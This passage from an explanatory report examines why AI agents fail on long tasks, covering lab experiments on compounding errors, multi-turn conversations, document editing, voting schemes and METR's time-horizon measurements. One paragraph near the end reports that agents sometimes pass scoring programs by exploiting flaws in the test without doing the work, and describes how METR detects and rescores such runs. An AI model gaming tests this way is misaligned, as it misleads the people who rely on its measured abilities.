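Longer context windows reduce the need to choose what to keep. By January 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer, and some optimists hope that windows will eventually hold the six months of experience that a new employee may need to become productive. At Ord's guess of a million tokens for an hour and a half of human work, six months of full-time work would come to about 700 million tokens. Newer models may need fewer, and an agent could discard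 most of them, but it would then have to choose what to keep. A long record also preserves the agent's own mistakes, which may lead to further mistakes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that performance may degrade when a company trains a model on short contexts and then runs it on long ones. If so, larger context windows help fully only when developers also pay to train models on long material.

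### Is learning on the job the main obstacle?

Patel argues in his 2025 essay that models can't do the work of employees mainly because they lack such learning. He writes that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, which would never be good enough.

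His evidence came from more than a hundred hours of trying to use models for his podcast. He rated them about five out of ten at tidying transcripts and picking clips, which are short, self-contained tasks, and he kept a person working on the transcripts. The models lacked knowledge of what he and his audience liked, and they had no way to acquire it over months as his editors had.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, partly disagreed in a comment on the essay at Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but both differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking. He also suspected that ordinary additional training would fix the problems with Patel's transcripts, and that software agents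 usually failed for other reasons, such as confusion.

Greenblatt's last point fits the evidence from tests. The people METR timed were generally new to the projects too, so months of experience can't explain why they succeeded where agents failed. Experience at a firm also wouldn't obviously stop an agent from working out a correct figure and later dropping it. Patel's argument is stronger for work that recurs in one organisation, such as closing the accounts each month, which a person does better the twelfth time than the first.

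Others accepted the limitation but doubted that it mattered as much. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that it doesn't affect the path of AI progress, and Transformer quotes him as expecting larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar case for context and memory files, though it describes its proposed method for training models to use them as an untested sketch. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says that most of the field now treats the problem as one of managing context.

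A more thorough solution would be to update the model's weights during use. The long-standing problem with this is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier knowledge. Companies can avoid much of it with LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, but LoRA suits small adjustments better than new skills. In November 2025, Google researchers presented Nested Learning, in which some parts of a model change quickly and others slowly. Their prototype, Hope, beat standard designs on language and reasoning benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's leading model at the time. Bing Liu, a specialist in the field, told the publication Transformer that Hope probably just forgets a little less. Google hadn't tested whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

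Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In June of that year, Patel was still complaining that AI companies waste the experience of deployed models. The companies have some reason to be cautious. *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, published by IBM, quotes IBM engineer Gabe Goodhart on the value of a system that works today because it worked yesterday. If a model kept changing, its earlier safety tests could become invalid, and an accounts department using it would have trouble explaining to an auditor why it treated the same invoice differently in March and April.

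### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Patel says AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skills, such as persisting through errors and ambiguity, that also work where nobody can check the result. Direct evidence is scarce. R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, did well in mathematics, programming and science but had limited ability in writing and open-ended questions. Its skills may have transferred poorly, but DeepSeek had also skipped the usual stage in which a model studies examples of good answers, which could also explain the weakness. DeepSeek later added such examples and preference scores to make R1, so R1's better writing doesn't show that the skills transferred.

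Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures. On those three, models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures focus on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, with no outside tools. A program scores the results, so easy checking was apparently not enough to speed up progress. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hadn't focused on working under such tight limits. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

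Ord hypothesises that reinforcement learning greatly improves a model's abilities in the areas developers choose but does little for its abilities elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing agents, for which training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Those agents started without any general knowledge, whereas language models have already gained it in pre-training, so the example may have limited relevance to them.

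Patel reads Amodei's remark about context lengths as a hint that skills may not transfer fully from short tasks to long ones. Agents have succeeded on some 12-hour programming tasks, which could be evidence of transfer, but developers may have trained them on assignments nearly as long. Companies don't usually publish the length of their training attempts, so outsiders can't tell how much of that success comes from transfer.

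## Laboratory experiments that make a simple task longer

In the laboratory, researchers can vary a task's length without changing its difficulty, which METR's tests don't do. The researchers take a step that a model almost always gets right and have the model repeat it many times.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a simple task from a list that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total that starts at zero, and reports the result. If "chair" is 14 and "river" is −30, the right answers are 14 and then −16. Because the researchers supply the numbers and the order of the words, the model needs no outside knowledge and only has to carry out a plan it has been given. The researchers call this execution.

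The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, and told them to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 percent chance of getting every total right through turn 15. If its accuracy were the same at every step, it would have to be about 95.5 percent or lower, which is hard to reconcile with its nearly perfect accuracy on the first step.

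Sinha and colleagues judged each answer against the total the model had reported one turn earlier, so a single early slip didn't make all the later answers wrong. Measured this way, accuracy still fell from turn to turn, whereas the pⁿ model assumes it stays constant. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both started out almost perfect, so a one-step test would have shown little difference between them.

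Giving the models several words per turn, so that the same number of additions took fewer turns, had no consistent effect. Qwen3-32B did worse with many easy turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with a medium number of words per turn. Splitting work into smaller pieces evidently doesn't help if the model still has to keep the whole conversation in context.

### Planting mistakes in the history

Accuracy could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

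Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted mistakes in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Greater size largely solved the problem of length, at least over 100 turns. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the share of planted mistakes rose.

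Sinha and colleagues suspect that pre-training is responsible, because after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it directly.

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering, and they were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely ones. The experiment also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers, so they may have handled each turn independently. Models without that reinforcement learning still deteriorated when the researchers prompted them to write out their steps.

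Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. When models could reason, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors came at a constant rate, GPT-5 would have made one uncorrected error in about 9,800 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in about 540.

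Checking for errors proved harder than the theory of error recovery suggests. When told to recheck the running total on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better. That is safe for a running sum, since the last total contains everything the model needs, but an agent closing a company's books might need a contract clause it read two days ago.

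Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed runs on three benchmarks to see whether agents also fail this way outside the laboratory. They judged that about 48 percent of the failures on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33 percent on the shopping test WebShop and 20 percent on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These figures are rough because, as the researchers acknowledge, judging individual steps is subjective. An agent that keeps repeating a failed search might be copying its earlier behaviour, or it might be unable to find a better approach.

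The addition task also has only one correct path, and its scoring gives the model no credit for correcting a mistake later. Many office jobs can be done in more than one way and can still succeed if a mistake is fixed along the way, but they also have many more ways to go wrong.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In the addition experiment, the model received its instructions in the first turn. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) kept the task the same but changed when the model received its details.

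In one experiment, researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests of six kinds of work, including Python programming, database queries, school arithmetic and summaries of about 20 documents, and split each instruction into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to collect 60. (He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours.) In the split version, the model is first asked only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. A second model, playing the user, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages.

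Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39 percent lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Rewording wasn't the main cause, because models that got all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95 percent of their original score. Scores fell even though the conversations gave models an advantage on tasks with a definite right answer. Models often had several tries at these tasks, and the conversation ended as soon as they got the answer right.

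In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already became unreliable when the instruction was split across two turns, and splitting it across as many as eight made no major difference. Translation showed no clear loss. The models received a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time, and a new pair rarely changes how to translate the earlier ones, whereas a fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. The difficulty therefore seems to come from information that forces the model to revise earlier work, which a long conversation doesn't necessarily contain.

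Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess the missing details, offer a complete answer too early and then build on it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Reasoning had protected models from planted arithmetic mistakes, but in those tests the models had every fact they needed.

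One comparison isolates the harm done by the earlier answers. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces as a list in a fresh conversation, but 76.6 when it received the same list at the end of a conversation in which it had already been guessing. Without the final list, it scored 59.1. Repeating all the known pieces at every turn, which a harness could do in practice, raised that score only to 65.3.

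The models kept most of their ability but became less consistent. A model's score in its best tenth of runs on an instruction fell by 16 percent on average, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the randomness in word choice to zero still left a gap of about 30 points for GPT-4o. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

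The simulated users never changed their minds, and they always supplied every necessary fact by the end, so real conversations could well go worse. But nobody told the models that the instructions might be incomplete or encouraged them to ask questions first, and a company could easily do both. The experiment measured how these models, all from 2025 or earlier, behaved by default.

### Damage that stays in the document

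A user can escape a bad conversation by starting a new one. That no longer works once the mistake is in the ledger.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of document editing in 52 fields, from crystallography to recipes. Each edit is paired with another that reverses it. In one accounting example, the model splits the ledger of the nonprofit Hack Club into separate files by type of expense. A new session, with no memory of the first, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If both edits are perfect, the result matches the original, so a program can score the work without a reference answer written by an expert.

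The researchers chained ten of these pairs together, making 20 edits. They wrote a separate scoring program for each field because ordinary measures of similar wording don't distinguish important changes from harmless ones. For example, changing 200 grams of butter in a recipe to 800 grams loses many points, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms loses none.

The table gives the average share of the original that survived, for six of the 19 models. A severe loss means a drop of at least 10 points in one pair of edits.

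| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe loss by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three best models lost 25 percent on average, and the average across all 19 was 50 percent. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if at least 98 percent survived all 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python was the only field in which most models met it (17 of 19). GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have misled anyone choosing between them.

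Losses within individual runs were much less even than the smooth averages suggest. Models often completed one pair of edits with almost no loss, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in another. These severe losses account for about 80 percent of the total loss. GPT-5.4 had a severe loss in the first pair of edits in 13.9 percent of runs. If every pair had carried that same risk for every document, about 78 percent of its runs would have had a severe loss by the tenth pair, but only 55 percent did.

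So the risk of a first severe loss built up more slowly than a constant rate would imply, let alone a rising one. Some documents and edits are probably much riskier than others, and a similar mix of easy and hard tasks could explain METR's curves. Most documents also had fewer than ten possible edits, so the researchers repeated some, and a model that has handled an edit safely once may well do so again. This doesn't contradict the addition experiment, because models there saw a record of their own mistakes, while here each session began with only the instruction and the files, including any earlier damage.

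Length did make other problems worse. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4 percent of documents of about 1,000 tokens through 20 edits, but 59.9 percent of documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant files from the model's context improved its score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting it or sorting its contents into classes, were harder than local changes.

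Four GPT models did somewhat worse with tools for reading and writing files and running code than when they wrote out the new version directly. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent. The harness was basic, though, and the researchers had deliberately left out edits that a short program could do alone. Better software could probably prevent some of the damage by keeping the original and comparing each new version with it, but the right comparison isn't always obvious. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a count of ledger entries would reveal, while the best models mostly altered it. A count wouldn't reveal a changed amount, and even a correct total wouldn't reveal an expense moved to the wrong category.

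Half of the edits undo the other half only so that the result can be scored, and few people reverse every edit they request. The score also can't show which edit in a pair caused the damage. A more serious difference from office work is that nobody checks the document between edits, though full delegation would work roughly that way.

The results are improving quickly. The surviving share in the table rose from 14.7 percent for the GPT-4o version to 71.5 percent for the GPT-5.4 version, which is 16 months newer. None of the laboratory experiments described here included Claude Fable 5, the best model on the accounting tasks, so their figures are a better guide to the types of failure than to how often current models fail.

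### Are the errors random or consistent?

Another attempt can correct a slip that varies from run to run, but not a policy that the agent misreads every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these patterns with a standard division from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model errs in the same way every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent. A model can become more accurate and still score higher on this measure if its bias falls faster than its variance.

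Researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on tests that included science questions and software repairs. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length and found that the longer half was less consistent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

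That comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, but it doesn't prove that length causes the inconsistency. A model that is already confused may write more. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Unrequested long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of inconsistency than a cause of it.

On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were just as inconsistent or more so, though Hägele and colleagues describe that last trend as noisy.

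This finding is compatible with METR's finding that repeated runs of a task usually had the same outcome, though the two seem to conflict. METR's result concerns whether a run passed or failed, while Hägele and colleagues measured which answer a model chose or which software tests its code passed, and an agent can fail every run of a task in a different way.

Averaging several answers can reduce inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, as expected in theory. The bias didn't change, so averaging wouldn't correct the misread policy. Averaging is also impractical for many actions. A company can have five agents calculate what it owes a supplier, but only one should make the payment.

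### Voting on a million separate moves

Such actions cause less trouble if the agents vote before any of them acts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely with a few more.

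The system gives each move to a new agent. The agent receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current disk positions, and returns one move and the resulting positions. No agent sees the long history that had caused trouble in the addition task. For each move, several agents answer independently until one answer leads every other by *k* votes.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. For every order of votes that gives the right answer a lead of *k*, there is a mirror image that gives the wrong answer the same lead. The mirror image is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. It follows that:

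chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

When *p* is 0.99, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 with a lead of one vote and 970,299 to 1 (99³ to 1) with a lead of three. The chance of solving the whole puzzle without error is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of 1,048,575.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no error in the whole puzzle | Average votes per move |
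|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | about 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | about 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | about 4 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more votes and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

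For the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model without special training in reasoning. It got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. According to the formula, requiring a three-vote lead at that error rate gives the system a better than 99 percent chance of solving the puzzle. The system did solve it, with every move correct.

The votes weren't perfectly independent. In a trial on 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two attempts, but in the full run more moves began with two wrong votes than chance would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding any answer that had the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10 percent, another case in which unusual length went with confusion.

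Sinha and colleagues gained very little from majority voting on their addition task. Their voters were copies of Gemma3-12B that all continued the same conversation, including its mistakes, which may have led them to make the same errors, whereas Meyerson and colleagues' agents were given only the current position. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that how well voting works depends heavily on what the voters are given.

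Voting also depends on small steps. As with the thousand invoices, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per move would almost never get a block of 1,000 moves entirely right. Two agents would therefore hardly ever agree on a correct block, and voting on the finished solution would not work. Voting on each move works because agents usually get a single move right, and the right answer is easy to recognise because agents who agree write exactly the same thing.

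This method requires someone to know the steps beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and they point out that an ordinary program could have solved the puzzle. The agents must also choose the right move more often than any wrong one at every step. If most agents misread a single position, the run would fail, and extra votes would only make the mistake more certain. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues let agents divide the work themselves and vote on how to divide it, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They write that the central open question is whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly divide this way.

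Only part of the monthly close can be divided. Agents matching invoices can compare their answers exactly, but two sensible estimates of a disputed bill may differ. The disk positions give the next agent everything it needs to continue the puzzle, but a short note could not contain everything relevant about the company.

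## How long a task AI can complete: the time-horizon measurements

Unlike running sums and disk puzzles, most jobs don't come in equal steps, so METR's time horizons measure tasks by the time a skilled person needs. People often misread a horizon as the time an agent can work alone. According to METR, agents that complete a task are usually several times faster than a person, largely because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

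### From 170 tasks to one number

METR starts by choosing tasks that a program can score. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems that each take eight hours. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Converting data to a new format, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

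METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. For the original study, METR collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times for each task. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. The researchers had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated the lengths themselves.

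The agents then attempt every task six times, down from eight in the original study. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so four variants of one task count as two tasks.

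Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the formula in an equivalent form that uses the logarithm of human time. Every doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by the same factor, whether the task grows from one hour to two or from eight to 16.

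Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and its β was about 1, so its odds of success halved with each doubling of task length. The odds were even at 59 minutes, 1 to 2 at about two hours (a 33 percent success rate), and 1 to 4 at about four hours (20 percent). Its 80% horizon, where the odds were 4 to 1, was about 15 minutes.

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can still be too unreliable for a company to hand it shorter tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve (β of about 0.6), so the formula gives it a success rate of only 74% on two-hour tasks. One of the study's main authors writes in a note for METR that some work needs a success rate above 98% before it is worth automating, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

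### The series since GPT-4

METR has revised its estimates twice. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected a mistake in regularization, which limits how closely a fitted curve follows noise in the data. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

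The table separates METR's 2025 estimates from those Lee took from METR's chart in April 2026, after the correction. The last row comes from METR's own page.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, 2025 estimate | 50% horizon after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 50 min | – |
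| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | at least 16 h, beyond the reliable range |

GPT-5's horizon rose between the two columns even though the correction lowered recent values, so the January revision must have caused the increase. Differences of that size between two models mean little.

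The rate of growth is better established than any single value. A set of tasks that happens to suit AI raises every model's horizon without shortening the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days (margin of error 166 to 240 days) since 2019, when GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds. That rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 each year.

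Growth since then has been faster. Kwa and colleagues had already estimated a doubling time of 143 days for models released in 2024, and o3 was clearly above the long-run trend. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The corrected column in the table shows the same acceleration. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, doubling about every six months. It then grew eighteenfold in 14 months, doubling every three and a half months.

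Some of the early growth came from agents handling their own mistakes better. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Still, the drop in repeated failures fits with agents getting better at recovering from errors, which in theory lengthens the tasks they can finish as much as making fewer errors does.

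### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes to find the length at which it succeeds half the time. By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that agents failed. METR (2026) reported that February that the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the larger set.

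As a result, the margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, or more than three and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that range are more than a year of progress apart. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who warned that people should take descriptions of extreme noise in these figures literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour figure at face value, even though she works at METR and thought the result showed that her January forecasts were much too cautious. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

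A second reason for caution, according to Cotra, is that METR has more often had to guess how long the longest tasks take a person. The METR note reports a colleague's worry that a consistent error in those guesses could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

If METR overestimates the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two but gets the others right, then by a rough calculation Opus 4.6's horizon would be six hours. Growth from GPT-5's three hours would be one doubling in six months, instead of the two in the published figures. Over the whole period since GPT-4, the same error changes the doubling time only from about 4.6 months to 5.4. Large errors on a few tasks can therefore weaken claims of a recent speed-up much more than they change the long-run trend.

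METR could time people instead of guessing how long tasks take, but this gets expensive. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. If about half of all attempts fail, and failures last as long as successes, one successful timing of a 40-hour task takes about 80 hours of paid work. A hundred such tasks would need about 8,000 hours, more than three times the total for the original study, and each task would still have only one successful timing.

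METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people, because they often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. If anything, this choice understates AI time horizons. Suppose one tester finishes in four hours and two others are still stuck after eight. METR would record the task as four hours long. Counting each failure as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours would raise that estimate, and with it the horizon of any agent that completed the task.

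Cheating can raise the measured horizon, because an agent can sometimes pass the scoring program without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones and change their scores where necessary. Near the top of the range, these decisions can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose an agent passes 60 percent of 16-hour tasks and its curve is as flat as Opus 4.6's. The formula gives a 50% horizon of about 31 hours. If the reviewers reject one in six of those passes as cheating, the success rate on 16-hour tasks falls to 50 percent and the horizon falls to 16 hours, provided the slope stays the same.

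Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, a length at which METR has more tasks than it does near the ceiling. Uncertainty about the long tasks still affects this figure, because METR reads the 80% and 50% horizons from the same fitted curve.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested publicly available models on work that could speed up AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can check, but the models did less well on the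 tests of judgement that METR added.

The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the working-week and 3.6-month figures from the technology publication The Information, and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models.

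The new doubling time is a little shorter than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's previous chart, but longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January. The rapid growth since 2024 therefore appears to have continued without accelerating further. The week-long horizon also fits this pattern. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew from 12 hours to 40 in the seven months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, doubling every four months.

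This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the 12-hour figure has a very large margin of error, the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and "about a working week" is a rounded description. METR also estimated the length of the new tasks, so the earlier concern about guessed times is greater here. If the week-long tasks actually took people 20 hours, the same calculation would give a doubling time of more than nine months.

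METR acknowledges in the full title of its post that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Kinniment and colleagues explain in one appendix how they estimated difficulty and timed people, and cover diagnostic checks on the time horizon in another. Six weeks earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended that readers always interpret time horizons alongside such checks, particularly as benchmarks add longer tasks.

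### Messier tasks

A single time horizon doesn't distinguish between one-hour tasks, although they can differ in many ways. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure some of these differences by scoring their longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited, and whether the surroundings change while the agent works.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. In the failed runs they read, the researchers noticed that agents had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had pointed out. Both problems also affect the monthly close, where accounts can agree and still be wrong, and where the agent may have no obvious reason to open the document that matters.

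Performance on messier tasks nevertheless improved at a similar rate, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. If the two rates were equal, agents would reach any given task length later on messy work than on clean work, but the delay would stay constant. For example, if agents could handle messy tasks only a quarter as long as clean ones, and both lengths doubled every four months, the delay would be eight months. The gap in hours would still grow. When agents could handle one-hour messy tasks and four-hour clean ones, the gap would be three hours, and eight months later it would be 12.

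That is encouraging for anyone who expects AI to take over messy work soon, but the comparison covers only the kinds of messiness found in METR's tasks. None of the tasks involve working with others or doing work whose quality people dispute, so the comparison can't show how fast agents are improving at either. The feature most likely to matter in an office may be missing from all the tasks.

### Differences between fields

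The subject area changes the horizon much more than messiness did within METR's tasks. When METR applied its method elsewhere, it found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software. For visual computer use, where an agent works from the picture on the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on such work. METR attributes this partly to poor perception. METR also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

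Horizons in the other fields also grew exponentially. If they grow as fast as those in software, a gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. But when an agent has trouble seeing which box it has ticked, the difficulty is in the individual steps, so it shows up in short tasks as well as long ones.

An AI agent that can rewrite the program that calculates depreciation may have trouble entering the result into an old accounting system that other software can't connect to, even though each job might take an employee the same ten minutes. METR expects time horizons across the full range of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model's reported time horizon applies specifically to self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks.

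### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks. One of them, writing a program to match payments across currencies and time zones, has a 3,000-word specification and takes experts almost 24 hours. But he considers the whole exercise flawed because the graph's vertical axis expresses a task's difficulty as the time people need for it. A task that takes a person a long time may be easy for a machine, and models have failed at things people do in seconds, such as counting the letters in a word.

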